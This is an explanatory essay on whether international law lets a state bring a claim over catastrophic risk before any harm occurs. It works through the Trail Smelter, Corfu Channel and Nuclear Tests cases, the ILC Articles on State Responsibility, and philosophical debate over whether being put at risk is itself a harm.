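# Whether a state can bring a legal claim over catastrophic risk before any harm occurs

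## Damage, risk and breach in the law between states

The international law of state responsibility determines when one state has wronged another and what it owes as a result. Courts and governments developed most of this law in disputes over damage that had already happened, meaning actual loss to people, property, territory or the environment. It is poorly suited to catastrophic risk, because a state that waits for the damage may be unable to bring a claim afterwards.

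Suppose that a state licenses a laboratory near its border to work on a lethal virus, and that scientists in the neighbouring state think an escape could kill millions. Nothing has escaped, and the host government considers the laboratory safe. Has the host already broken the law? If so, what can the neighbour ask for? The same questions come up for radioactive fall-out, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI. The host is the state of origin, meaning the state in whose territory or under whose control the risky activity takes place. The neighbour is a threatened state. So far it has suffered only exposure, which is a risk of damage that may never come.

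### Two disputes over damage already done

The usual starting point is a dispute over a lead and zinc smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the United States border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and damaged crops and timber in the state of Washington. In a treaty of 1935, Canada agreed to pay $350,000 for all damage before 1932, and the two governments set up a three-member tribunal to deal with the rest. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) contains the tribunal's decisions of 1938 and 1941.

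In 1938 the tribunal dealt mostly with compensation. The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest, and was awarded $78,000, all for harm to land and timber. The tribunal found no proof of separate harm to livestock or town property, and it called the losses of local businesses "too indirect, remote and uncertain" to appraise. The United States had also claimed for the violation of its sovereignty, but the only sum it listed under that heading was the cost of investigating the fumes. The tribunal held that the treaty did not cover that cost, so it never decided whether the fumes had violated sovereignty. *Trail Smelter* therefore supports neither side of the argument over whether sending a pollutant across a border is a wrong even when it causes no damage.

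The 1941 decision is more relevant to a threatened state. The tribunal found that the United States had failed to prove any damage between October 1937 and October 1940. It still imposed a permanent regime on the smelter, because it thought uncontrolled operation might cause damage in future. The regime capped hourly sulphur emissions according to the season, time of day, wind and air turbulence. For example, the smelter had to act if the wind was unfavourable during the growing season and a recorder six miles below it showed 0.3 parts per million of sulphur dioxide for two consecutive twenty-minute periods. It then had to cut its emissions by four tons of sulphur an hour, or shut down completely if the air was too still.

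So an international tribunal regulated a risk, in detail, after three years without proven damage. This helps the threatened state less than it seems to, because the two governments had asked the tribunal about the smelter's future conduct only on condition that damage had occurred since 1932. The tribunal had to find past damage before it could make an order about the future. It also rejected a United States proposal for a fixed payment whenever the gas passed a set concentration for a set time, which would have made Canada pay for exposure alone, without proof of damage. The tribunal's ground was that this would hamper the smelter unduly. It did allow the United States up to $7,500 a year for agents to watch for damage, but only for years in which the two governments agreed that damage had occurred.

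The tribunal's statement of principle, which lawyers still quote, also concerns causing injury. Under it, no state has the right to use its territory, or permit its use, so as "to cause injury by fumes" in another state, when the case is serious and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. The tribunal knew of no earlier international decision on air pollution, so it borrowed from courts that settle disputes within federations, chiefly the United States Supreme Court.

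One of the borrowed cases, from Switzerland, does concern pure danger. The canton of Soleure sued the canton of Argovia over a shooting range that endangered its territory, and the Swiss Federal Court ordered the shooting to stop. Argovia then planned improvements. Soleure wanted every trace of danger gone, and the court thought that this went too far, since absolutely safe ranges existed only in mountain valleys. It let the shooting resume once Argovia had made the improvements. Here, then, is an order to stop that rests on endangerment, with a limit built in: the neighbour can insist on precautions but not on zero risk. (It is an order between cantons under a common federal court, which is a good deal easier to get than one between states.)

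The other founding case is the *Corfu Channel case* (1949), decided by the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the United Nations court for disputes between states. Britain brought the case against Albania after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel on 22 October 1946. By the British government's count, 44 men died and 42 were injured. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, and the judges refused to presume that Albania knew of them merely because it controlled the waters. But because a state's control over its territory keeps the victim from getting direct proof, they let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, provided that it left no room for reasonable doubt.

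In the Corfu Channel case, the majority of the International Court of Justice concluded that Albania must have known about the mines in its waters. The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, the minelayers would have needed at least two hours, and naval experts who visited the place concluded that a normal look-out must have noticed them. The majority held that Albania should therefore have warned approaching ships. Albanian look-outs reported the British squadron almost two hours before the first explosion, but no one sent a warning. The judges derived the duty to warn from considerations of humanity, from the freedom of maritime communication, and from every state's obligation "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts against the rights of other states. By eleven votes to five, they held Albania responsible and bound to pay compensation.

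In the Corfu Channel case, Albania did wrong by failing to warn ships about a danger it knew of, and it had failed to do so before the first ship struck a mine. The court did not have to decide whether Britain would still have had a claim if the squadron had passed unharmed, because the parties had asked about Albania's responsibility only for the explosions and the resulting losses.

The judges did recognise a wrong without damage in the other half of the same case. Three weeks after the explosions, the British Navy swept the channel against Albania's express wishes and cut 22 mines. Albania suffered no loss that could be valued in money, but the judges held that Britain had violated its sovereignty and that the court's declaration of this was "appropriate satisfaction". British ships had physically entered Albanian waters, though, and it is much harder to say whether a mere risk can count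 as that sort of intrusion.

### When a state has broken the law

The standard modern account is the International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), usually called the Articles on State Responsibility. The Commission is a United Nations body of lawyers that codifies and develops international law. The Articles are not a treaty. Bodansky and Crook note in *The ILC's State Responsibility Articles* that the UN General Assembly commended them to governments in December 2001 without deciding their future.

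Under Article 1, a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits. Under Article 2, an act or omission is wrongful when it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's international obligations. Attribution matters a great deal when a private company runs the dangerous activity, because the company's carelessness is not automatically attributable to the state. But a government's failure to license, inspect or warn is its own omission. Albania, for example, was held responsible for failing to warn of the mines, not for laying them.

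Article 2 does not mention damage. Some lawyers have argued that it should be included as a further condition. The International Law Commission replied in its commentary that this "depends on the content of the primary obligation" and that there is no general rule. The Commission gives the example of a treaty that obliges its parties to enact a uniform law. A party that fails to enact the law is in breach, and the other parties need not show any loss.

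Primary rules set out what states must and must not do, while secondary rules determine when a state has broken a primary rule and what follows. The International Law Commission (2001) deliberately confined the Articles to secondary rules, since codifying the primary ones would have meant restating most of international law. The laboratory's neighbour therefore cannot establish a breach from the Articles alone. It has to find a particular duty that the host owes it and work out what that duty forbids. If the duty is not to cause serious harm across the border, the host has not yet breached it. If the duty is to take proper care against such harm, a reckless host may already be in breach before any harm occurs, although lawyers dispute this, largely over Article 14(3), on the timing of a breach.

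Behind that example lies a distinction between duties of result and duties of conduct. A state breaches a duty of result if the outcome fails to come about, however hard it tried. A duty of conduct is a duty to make a proper effort. The usual measure of that effort is due diligence, which means reasonable care in the circumstances without a guarantee of success. Townley (2018), in *The Rise of Risk in International Law*, observes that duties to prevent harm are seldom absolute and more often oblige a state to take measures that reduce a risk. He also treats risk as something distinct from harm and prior to it, so that a risk can oblige a state to act before anyone suffers. A duty of conduct cuts both ways. The careful host is not in breach even if the virus escapes and kills people next door, while the careless one might be in breach though nothing ever escapes. (The Commission handled lawful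 but hazardous activities in a separate project, which ended in its Articles on Prevention; Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, traces the split to the view that responsibility for risk has an entirely different basis.)

The UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) also distinguish "injury" from "damage", though people use the words interchangeably. Article 31 requires a responsible state to make full reparation for the injury it has caused, and states that injury "includes any damage, whether material or moral". Moral damage covers things without a market price, such as grief or affront. Injury is therefore the broader term, and a state can suffer it when another state violates its rights, even if its people and property are unharmed. Albania made this kind of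 complaint about the minesweeping, and a threatened state that sues before any accident has to establish a similar one.

The state must also be entitled to complain. The Articles extend that right beyond the direct victim, unlike an older theory, which the Commission associates with the Italian jurist Dionisio Anzilotti, that treated responsibility as a matter only between wrongdoer and victim. Under Article 42, a state counts as injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to it individually. It also counts as injured if the wrongdoer owed the duty to a group or to all states, and the breach either specially affects it or radically changes the position of every state to which the wrongdoer owed the duty. Article 48 lets a state that is not injured complain if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which it belongs or is owed to all (*erga omnes*). The ICJ recognised obligations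 owed to all in the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, and gave the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination as examples. A state complaining under Article 48 can demand that the breach stop and that the wrongdoer promise not to repeat it. It can also demand reparation for those whom the breach has hurt, but not for itself.

### What a state can ask for, and where

Much of the confusion about whether a threatened state "has a claim" arises because "claim" has more than one meaning. In its weakest sense, a claim is a diplomatic protest, in which one government tells another that it considers the other's conduct unlawful. A state can protest without going to court or getting anyone's permission. The United States was still writing to Ottawa about the smelter in January 1934, years after the trouble began.

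In court, a state can ask for a declaration that the other side broke the law, as Albania successfully did over the minesweeping. It can ask for an order that the other side stop, or continue only under conditions, as at Trail. While the case is pending, it can ask for provisional measures (called interim measures in older texts), which are binding orders that protect the parties' rights until judgment. These matter more than usual for a catastrophic risk, because a case can last for years and the accident could happen before it ends. A state can also ask for compensation, which is money for damage. Before an accident, a threatened state has little or no damage to claim for, but that alone does not require a court to refuse it a declaration or an order.

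All of these except the protest need a court with power over the defendant, and an international court has that power only if the states consent. They can do so through a special agreement for one dispute, a clause in a treaty, or a standing declaration that accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). The Trail tribunal described its powers as "derived from and limited by" the treaty of 1935. Britain began the Corfu case alone. Albania objected, the ICJ rejected the objection, and the two governments put a special agreement before it the same day. Albania later argued that the agreement did not allow the judges to set the amount of compensation, but they held that it did. A state can therefore have a sound claim that no court has the power to hear. A court that dismisses a case for lack of consent has not decided whether the defendant acted lawfully.

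Governments and lawyers have taken four positions on whether a threatened state has a claim before harm occurs. The first is that exposure to the risk is itself a violation, because each state has the right to decide what dangers its people and territory will bear. The second is that a state has no claim unless it can prove damage. The third is that the state where the risk originates does wrong if it fails to take proper measures against a serious risk, whether or not harm follows. The fourth is that any state may enforce a duty owed to all states, even if the danger threatens it no more than the others.

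## The claim by Australia and New Zealand that exposure itself violates sovereignty

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France in the ICJ over nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Both argued that France violated their rights simply by exposing them to fall-out, even if nobody could show that it had hurt anyone. The judges never decided whether this was correct. The argument would let a threatened state bring a claim without proving harm, but it relies heavily on the fact that fall-out had actually reached the two countries.

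### Ten years of protest

France announced in 1963 that it would move its nuclear testing to the Pacific. Its main firing site was Mururoa, an atoll in French Polynesia about 6,000 kilometres east of the Australian mainland. The Government of Australia's *Application Instituting Proceedings* (1973) lists 29 explosions at the French test centre between 1966 and 1972. All took place in the atmosphere, and the largest came from two-megaton hydrogen bombs.

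Distance gave less protection than one might expect. Winds carry debris in the lower atmosphere around the hemisphere in three or four weeks, and rain and snow wash some of it down on the way. Debris in the stratosphere takes longer to fall, and by the time it lands only long-lived substances such as strontium-90 and caesium-137 remain. These enter crops and animals, and then people. Australia estimated that French tests accounted for about three quarters of the long-lived fission products then in the southern atmosphere.

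For ten years Australian governments protested against French nuclear tests, expressing regret and deep concern but never calling the tests illegal. Then the Labor Party won an election on a platform that opposed nuclear weapons. On 3 January 1973 the Australian ambassador in Paris told the French foreign minister that further tests would be unlawful. He argued that the tests changed physical conditions on and over Australian territory, polluted the air and the sea, interfered with navigation, and broke legal norms on atmospheric testing. He asked for a formal assurance that the tests would stop and warned that Australia would otherwise turn to legal remedies.

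France's ambassador replied on 7 February that his country had suffered three invasions in a century and needed a deterrent until the other nuclear powers disarmed. He wrote that France had chosen remote, uninhabited atolls and had monitored radioactivity around the globe since 1966. He then identified a weakness in Australia's legal case. France understood that Australia did not allege any damage already ascertained. If so, Australia had to be complaining that France had exceeded some legal limit on radioactive pollution, and the French government could not see what that limit was or where it came from. It suspected that Australia was really claiming that atmospheric tests were automatically unlawful, which France denied.

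The two governments met in Paris in April. France refused to stop testing or to disclose the dates or expected size of the coming explosions. Australia offered to hold off from suing while scientists from both countries discussed the danger, if France promised reasonable notice of the next test, such as a month. France rejected the offer but agreed to the talks. They ended on 9 May with France's position unchanged, and Australia filed its case the same day.

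(Australia's own record was awkward. In 1962 it had agreed to let the United States use Christmas Island for tests, as the French government had pointed out in 1963. Australia's answer was that people had since learned more about fall-out, and that the treaty of 1963 against atmospheric tests, which more than a hundred states had joined by 1973, had led to a new rule of customary law. France was not among them.)

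### Three rights and no proof of damage

Australia claimed that the French tests violated three rights.

1. Every state has a right to be free from atmospheric nuclear tests by any country. Australia based this on a rule of customary law that it said had grown up since the 1950s.
2. Every state has a right, as sovereign over its territory, to keep out fall-out to which it has not consented.
3. Every state has a right to the freedom of the high seas. Australia said that France infringed it by polluting the ocean and by closing large areas to ships and aircraft during the tests.

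The sovereignty claim matters most for a threatened state. In *Joint Dissenting Opinion*, Onyeama, Dillard and colleagues (1974) separated it into three strands: that the fall-out trespassed on Australian territory, that it had harmful effects there, and that it impaired Australia's independent right to determine what happens within its territory, which Australia called its "decisional sovereignty". In its application, Australia specified that this right included deciding whether its people "shall be exposed to radiation from artificial sources".

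The reasoning behind decisional sovereignty came from radiation protection. Australia cited two principles that it and other countries followed at home: any radiation, however slight, is potentially harmful, and nobody should receive man-made radiation without a compensating benefit. A government can license a hospital X-ray machine, cap the dose, and judge that the diagnoses are worth the risk. The Australian government could not set the dose from the Mururoa fall-out, and Australians got no benefit in return. The complaint would hold even if the dose were tiny, because it is about who decides whether the risk is worth taking.

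Australia relied on a range of legal materials that affirm a state's exclusive authority over its own territory. It cited the *Corfu Channel* judgment and the 1928 *Island of Palmas* arbitration, a classic source on sovereignty. It also cited United Nations declarations on satellite broadcasting, presumably because a broadcast can also enter a country without consent and without hurting anybody. As a fallback, it argued that if France had a right to test, it was abusing that right.

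Australia contended that the tests violated each of the three rights "independently of proof of damage", as Onyeama and colleagues noted. It also alleged harmful effects, and counted people's anxiety for themselves and their children as an injury. It sought a declaration that further tests would be unlawful and an order against them, but no compensation.

New Zealand's claims, set out in the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (New Zealand v. France), Interim Protection* (1973), differ from Australia's. New Zealand objected to any nuclear test that gave rise to fall-out, not only atmospheric tests. It asserted a right that no radioactive material from testing enter its territory, and a separate right that such material cause no harm there, including "apprehension, anxiety and concern". It also claimed, for every state, a right to an environment free from "unjustified" artificial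 contamination. The word "unjustified" is an important concession that some contamination might be justified.

### What the scientists had found

Australia had a practical reason not to rest its case on damage. Its own National Radiation Advisory Committee reported on the French tests several times between 1967 and 1972, and New Zealand's National Radiation Laboratory reported on them in 1972. According to Onyeama and colleagues, all of these reports put the fall-out below the level that would damage public health. France quoted the reports, and in February 1973 its ambassador wrote to New Zealand's prime minister, dismissing worries about long-term effects as conjecture.

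The Australian and French scientists who met in May 1973 agreed on the amount of fall-out but disagreed on its biological risk. Instruments can measure radioactivity in soil or milk directly, but the harm from a very small dose has to be inferred. If every dose carries some danger, a small dose spread over a large population will probably injure a few people, though nobody will ever be able to identify them among the ordinary cases of leukaemia. If the body tolerates small doses, nobody will be injured. The Government of Australia admitted that the relation between dose and effect was uncertain, but insisted that there was undoubtedly some threat to life and health.

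The evidence put exposure beyond serious dispute but showed hardly any damage, so the claim was a very clear test of whether exposure alone violates sovereignty.

### The order of June 1973

France did not take part in the proceedings, but it told the court that its acceptance of jurisdiction excluded disputes about national defence, and that the 1928 treaty on which Australia relied had lapsed when the League of Nations dissolved. More tests were imminent, so Australia and New Zealand asked for interim measures.

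The International Court of Justice granted Australia and New Zealand interim protection by eight votes to six. In *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France), Interim Protection* (1973), the majority first found that there might be a basis for jurisdiction. It then held it sufficient that the information before the court, including reports by the United Nations' scientific committee on radiation, "does not exclude the possibility" that Australia might later show irreparable damage from fall-out. Australia did not have to show that damage was likely or even possible, only that it had not been ruled out. New Zealand's order used the same test.

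The order partly supports both sides on whether exposure is itself a wrong. The measure was about exposure, since it required France to avoid any test that left fall-out on Australian territory, however little. But the judges justified it by pointing to possible damage. If they had thought the arrival of fall-out alone was enough, they could have relied on the undisputed fact that some had arrived. They also said they were not prejudging the merits.

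Australia had asked that France stop all atmospheric tests, but the order protected only the right Australia claimed in respect of fall-out on its territory. The judges saw no need for measures to protect its other rights. In a declaration attached to the order (International Court of Justice, 1973), Sir Garfield Barwick, the Australian chief justice who sat as an additional judge for the case, read the measures as protecting only the inviolability of territory. He also thought that harm was likely, which went well beyond what the majority found. In another declaration, Judge Jiménez de Aréchaga wrote that the extent of any damage was a question for the merits.

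France went ahead with two more series, in July and August 1973 and from June to September 1974, twelve tests in all. Australia reported fresh fall-out and accused France of a "clear and deliberate breach" of the order. The judges recorded the accusation and never ruled on it. (Lawyers then disputed whether such orders were binding at all; the court settled that they are in 2001.)

### A promise in place of a judgment

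While the case was pending, French officials began to say that the atmospheric tests were nearly over. In June 1974 the president's office announced that France would be able to move to underground explosions after that summer's series. In July the president told a press conference that this round of atmospheric tests would be the last. In October the defence minister said there would be none in 1975.

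On 20 December 1974 the International Court of Justice used these statements to end the case, by nine votes to six. The majority found that Australia's real aim had always been to stop the tests, and that the declaration it asked for was only a means to that end. It held that a state can bind itself by a public statement if it intends to be bound, even when nobody accepts the promise or gives anything in return, and that France had done so. The majority concluded that Australia already had what it wanted, so the dispute had disappeared and the claim "no longer has any object". The Court's summary of the proceedings, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*, records the same outcome for New Zealand.

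The majority held that the French statements were a binding promise to hold no more atmospheric tests, which gave the applicants a commitment from a government that had refused to come to court. Australia had read the statements differently. Its attorney-general had told the Senate in September that, in legal terms, they gave the country no protection against further tests. The majority did not invite either government to argue the point.

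The International Court of Justice also did not rule on exposure. It noted that Australia alleged fall-out on its territory and that France called the amounts negligible, but it left both points for a hearing on the merits, which never took place. Several judges would have gone further against the applicants, including Gros, Petrén and Ignacio-Pinto, who doubted that there was a proper legal claim.

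### The four dissenters

The best judicial support for Australia is the joint dissent by Judges Onyeama, Dillard, Jiménez de Aréchaga and Waldock. They spent much of it disputing that the claim had lost its object. Australia had described the declaration of illegality as the "main prayer" in its application. Such a declaration would also have covered the twelve tests of 1973 and 1974, which no promise about 1975 could undo. And in *Corfu Channel* the court had treated a declaration that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty as a remedy in its own right.

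France and Australia disagreed about whether the fall-out was dangerous, but Onyeama and colleagues saw no reason to dismiss the case over that. In their view, whether sovereignty protects a state against fall-out was a question of international law, and so was "the point whether material damage is an essential element" in any such rule. Both questions belonged to the merits, and a court could not settle either before the parties had argued them. They considered Australia's legal interest in defending its own territory self-evident at that stage.

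The four dissenting judges wrote that they took no view on whether Australia's contentions were well or ill founded, though lawyers sometimes cite the dissent as if they had agreed with Australia. They were applying a low test, which asks only whether a claim has a rational and reasonably arguable basis in law. The dissent does show that four judges thought a state could bring a claim of exposure without damage and get a hearing. That helps a threatened state, since many such claims would otherwise be dismissed before the court considered their merits.

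### New Zealand's return in 1995

The majority in 1974 had allowed the applicant to ask the court to examine the situation if anything affected the basis of the judgment. France had withdrawn from the 1928 treaty in January 1974, so this was New Zealand's obvious way to return to the court when President Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would carry out a last series of underground tests at the Pacific sites.

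New Zealand filed its request in August 1995. It argued that its 1973 complaint had covered radioactive contamination from any kind of test, and its application was indeed worded that way. It said that the underground explosions might release radioactive material from the atoll into the sea, and that France could not lawfully proceed until it had assessed the environmental impact and shown that no such contamination would occur. In September the court dismissed the request by twelve votes to three, because the 1974 judgment had rested on a French promise about atmospheric tests and only a return to those tests could affect its basis. The judges added that their decision did not affect states' duties to respect and protect the environment. France carried out six underground tests before it stopped in January 1996.

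Judge Weeramantry dissented, as did Judge Koroma and Sir Geoffrey Palmer, New Zealand's ad hoc judge. Weeramantry thought the majority had confused the danger with its source, because New Zealand had complained in 1973 about radioactivity, and it made little difference to New Zealand whether this came through the air or the water. He concluded that France had a case to answer. He relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse a failure to guard against serious harm, and would have required France to show that the tests were safe. He also stressed the interests of later generations, since some of the material would stay radioactive for many thousands of years.

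This second case is closer to a claim based purely on risk than the first. In 1973 Australia could point to fall-out in its milk and soil, but in 1995 the radioactive material New Zealand feared was still inside the rock at Mururoa. New Zealand therefore changed its argument, probably wisely. It relied much less on the inviolability of its territory and much more on France's failure to assess the danger beforehand.

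In *Nuclear Tests*, the judges decided that France had bound itself to hold no more atmospheric tests in the South Pacific, that this left both claims without an object, and that underground tests did not reopen New Zealand's case. They did not decide whether customary law forbade atmospheric tests, whether depositing fall-out violates sovereignty, whether decisional sovereignty exists, or whether any of these claims needs proof of damage. The case can therefore be cited for the applicants' argument in their pleadings that exposure is a violation, but not as authority that the judges accepted or rejected it.

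### Would the argument cover a danger that has crossed nothing?

In the earlier example of the laboratory near the border, scientists work on a lethal virus and nothing has escaped. How much of Australia's case could the neighbouring state use?

The right to be free from atmospheric tests does not require anything to cross a border, so a claim of the same form could be made about research on lethal viruses. But the right depends on a ban on a specific activity. A neighbouring state could invoke such a right only if customary law banned the research, and it would then not need an argument from sovereignty. The freedom of the seas would not support a claim here.

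The remaining ground is sovereignty over territory. A complaint of trespass plainly fails, because nothing has entered the neighbouring state. The argument from decisional sovereignty, as Australia pleaded it, does not cover the laboratory either. Australia argued that fall-out deposited on its soil and dispersed in its airspace impaired its right to decide what happened there. Nothing comparable has happened on the neighbour's side of the border.

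One could extend this argument to a laboratory from which a virus might escape. The reason for decisional sovereignty was that each state should weigh for itself the risks and benefits that its people bear, and neighbouring states lose that choice when the laboratory operates, as they did when the bomb was tested. They may lose it more completely, because a government can respond to fall-out by monitoring milk or restricting its sale, but a government that hears of a virus only when it escapes may have no time to act.

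The extension is hard to limit. Almost everything a state does near a border, such as building dams, airports and chemical plants, puts someone on the other side at some risk. If each of these violated the neighbour's right to decide, each would need the neighbour's consent. The host also has decisional sovereignty, and its claim to determine what research takes place in its own territory is as good as the neighbour's claim to determine what dangers its people face. We cannot decide which of the two should give way by appealing to sovereignty.

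One of the judges saw the problem and asked Australia about it. Australia replied by distinguishing matter that crosses a border because of a "normal and natural use" of territory from matter that crosses for other reasons. Ordinary factory smoke would fall in the first group and fallout from nuclear explosions in the second. This distinction helps with bombs, which few states set off, but much less with laboratories or power stations, which many states have and which are dangerous only if something goes wrong.

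The idea of a compensating benefit might limit this right in a different way, but the two do not fit together easily. Suppose the laboratory is developing a vaccine that would save many lives in the neighbouring country. That benefit could justify the risk under the radiation principle, but it should not matter under the theory of decisional sovereignty, because the neighbour still did not get to choose. The French tests gave Australia no benefit and no say, so it never had to pick between the two theories.

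New Zealand's reliance on anxiety offers another way to bring a claim when nothing has crossed the border. People can fear a laboratory that has leaked nothing, and their fear already exists in their own country. But this makes the claim depend on how frightened people are, which may have little to do with how much danger they are in. A government could strengthen its case by alarming its citizens. And a state that hosted a reckless laboratory would escape liability if it kept the laboratory secret, because people in neighbouring states would not know enough to worry.

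### Is being put at risk a harm?

Philosophers of law have argued about the same problem between individuals, mostly in cases of negligence. One example is whether a pedestrian has suffered anything when a driver speeds past and misses them.

Claire Finkelstein argues in *Is Risk a Harm?* (2003) that people have an interest in their prospects as well as in how things turn out, so worsening someone's chances already sets back their welfare. On this view, Australia suffered damage, though of an unfamiliar kind, as soon as the fall-out raised the odds of disease. A threatened state could then accept that a claim requires damage, but it would have to persuade a court to count increased risk as damage.

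Stephen Perry disagrees, notably in *Risk, Harm, Interests, and Rights* (2007). He argues that a statement of risk describes either how often harm occurs in some group or how much we know about the case, and that neither is a fact about how well a particular person's life is going. If two people drink from a tainted well and only one falls ill, the other was lucky, but it is hard to say what she has lost. And if risk is itself a harm, the one who falls ill has apparently suffered two harms, the illness and the earlier chance of it, which is odd.

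John Oberdiek's *Imposing Risk* (2017) avoids some of these difficulties by locating the wrong in the loss of autonomy, because imposing a risk on someone forecloses options that would have been safe. If a man hides traps on a hillside and a walker happens to miss them all, she is physically unharmed, but he has still taken from her the possibility of a safe walk. Of the three accounts, this is by far the closest to decisional sovereignty, which was also a complaint about lost choice. It also suits the law of state responsibility better than Finkelstein's view does, because that law already accepts that a state can suffer injury without damage. It does not show that states have autonomy in the sense that people do, or establish how much risk one person may impose on another in ordinary life. Oberdiek does not think that every imposition of risk is wrong, so the question of limits arises here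 too.

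## The view that a state may complain only of proven damage

On this view, a government commits no legal wrong against its neighbours until it has harmed them. A threatened state may protest, negotiate or propose a treaty, but it has no claim to bring before a court. The clearest defence comes from Louis Ignacio-Pinto, a judge from Dahomey (now Benin), who voted against the interim order of June 1973 in the *Nuclear Tests* case. The French government and two other judges, Sture Petrén of Sweden and André Gros of France, also thought that Australia had no case, though some of their reasons could be wrong without undermining the others.

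### Responsibility after the fact

Ignacio-Pinto (1973), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Ignacio-Pinto*, said he strongly opposed all nuclear tests. He agreed that Australia faced a "considerable risk" from the fall-out and wanted it eliminated. But he knew of no law that let one state ask a court to stop another state's dangerous activities on that other state's territory. International law, he wrote, was still forming and contained "only a concept of responsibility after the fact". In his view, domestic law can define in advance what people must answer for, but between states, each government acts as it thinks fit within its sovereignty and must pay compensation if it causes genuine and clearly established damage.

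This rule has some advantages. A government can build a reactor without asking other states' permission, and is liable for the damage if it fails. The states involved do not have to agree beforehand on how dangerous the reactor is, which they often cannot do. Weak states also have some reason to favor the rule, because powerful states would probably make the most use of a right to object to risks abroad.

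France's own position was narrower. The Ministère des Affaires Étrangères' *White Paper on French Nuclear Tests* (1973) maintained that the tests were harmless and broke no existing law. It objected to judging them by new rules that were "unknown to positive law" (the law in force) and different from those applied to other countries' tests. In its note of February 1973, which Australia attached to its application, France had also cited a meeting of French scientists and scientists from five South American countries. They had found radioactivity below the level at which the International Commission on Radiological Protection thought there might be a risk.

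In the same note, France asked Australia to name the precise rule that France had broken. Ignacio-Pinto complained that Australia never answered. His complaint is slightly unfair, because Australia's application in May did assert three rights, but the application contained little legal argument. Gros (1974), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Gros*, counted 22 lines of it, ending with an invitation to the judges to rely on any other reason they thought relevant.

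Gros also explained that the missing rule mattered so much because Australia wanted the court to prohibit the tests, not award compensation. A state that sues for compensation can start from its losses, but Australia had to find a rule that made the tests unlawful and bound France in particular.

### Two equal sovereigns

Australia was sovereign over its territory and France over Mururoa. Ignacio-Pinto saw no hierarchy between the two rights, and asked why France's should "rank second". But the same objection applies to letting the tests continue until Australia proves damage, because that ranks Australia's right second.

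He could conclude from equality that France was free to act only if a state may do whatever no rule forbids. The *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision between a French and a Turkish ship, supports that premise. In it, the ICJ's predecessor held that nobody may presume restrictions on the independence of states. But *Corfu Channel* had since confirmed that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of other states, and the dispute was about whether fall-out infringed Australia's rights.

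Ignacio-Pinto also relied on Article 2(7) of the United Nations Charter, which bars the organisation from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but this does little to support his argument. In 1923, in a dispute between Britain and France over nationality decrees in Tunis and Morocco, the ICJ's predecessor held that the limits of domestic jurisdiction depend on how international relations develop. An explosion that scatters strontium over half the world is hard to regard as a purely domestic matter.

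### A veto for everyone

Ignacio-Pinto's best argument is that if the court accepted the Australian claim, international law would come close to forbidding states "any risk-producing activity" at home, and every state could intervene preventively in the affairs of every other. Suppose one country has a chemical plant upstream of its neighbour, and the neighbour has a nuclear power station near the border. If exposing another state to risk is itself a wrong, each country can have the other's plant shut, and both lose plants they would rather have kept. Because some risks are global, much of industry could operate only if no state objected.

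This argument is nearly decisive against the claim that exposure to risk by itself violates sovereignty. But Ignacio-Pinto wrote as if the law had to forbid either every risk or none. It could instead forbid governments from running serious risks without reasonable precautions. The Swiss court took roughly this approach in the shooting-range case. Under such a rule, each of the two neighbours could demand sound containment and proper inspections from the other, but could not shut the other down.

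He also treated a lawsuit as if it were an intervention. A state that sues has to persuade judges, who may find the risk trivial or the precautions adequate. A state with a veto only has to say no. (His rule does have the advantage that no court has to decide which risks are serious and which precautions are reasonable. Those are hard questions, and any middle course has to face them.)

### Losses that nobody can measure

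Ignacio-Pinto called the damage that Australia alleged "more or less hypothetical" and extremely difficult to assess. This is a valid objection to compensation, because nobody can put a sensible price on an injury that has not happened.

To issue a declaration or an order to stop, a court must find that the danger is real, but it does not have to put a monetary value on the harm. Ignacio-Pinto more or less made that finding himself when he agreed that the risk was considerable.

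Waiting also does not always make the damage easier to prove. If the French fall-out did cause a few cancers, no government could have "clearly established" which ones. Under Ignacio-Pinto's rule, France would have owed nothing for them, however long Australia waited to sue.

The objection is reasonable as a demand for evidence. A government should not be able to stop a foreign laboratory's work just by describing a disaster vividly. But this demand is especially hard to meet for kinds of accident that have never occurred, because there is no past record from which to estimate their probability.

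### Was there any law to apply?

Petrén voted with the majority in 1974, but he thought the claim had lacked an object from the start. In *Separate Opinion of Judge Petrén* (1974), he asked whether customary law prohibited atmospheric tests that drop fall-out on other countries. A customary rule exists when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it, so he looked for evidence of that belief.

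Petrén found very little evidence that international law prohibited atmospheric nuclear tests. The nuclear powers had carried out such tests, and China had just exploded a very powerful bomb in the atmosphere. The test-ban treaty of 1963 let a party withdraw, which suggested to Petrén that its drafters thought testing would otherwise be lawful. He saw no proof that enough countries capable of building a bomb had refrained from testing because they considered it illegal, which would have been the most useful evidence. Fall-out had landed on many countries, but he did not find that they had generally accused the testing powers of breaking the law. General Assembly resolutions showed strong opposition to the tests, but Petrén refused to count them as legal protests by one state against another. He concluded that the law was still at "the gestation stage".

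The point about withdrawal is weak, because the Genocide Convention also lets its parties leave, and nobody thinks a state that left could lawfully commit genocide. The rest of the argument is careful and may well have been right in 1974. Gros added that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union were still urging France to join the treaty, which would have been strange if its terms already bound France. He also thought that no custom could bind states that had consistently refused to accept it. McWhinney (2024) sets out the contrary argument, that nearly universal acceptance had made the ban binding even on governments that had not signed.

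Ignacio-Pinto put the worry about judges more bluntly, saying that the ICJ had no legislative powers. The worry is also practical, because the court depends on the consent of states, which they can withdraw. France withdrew from the 1928 treaty seven months after the interim order.

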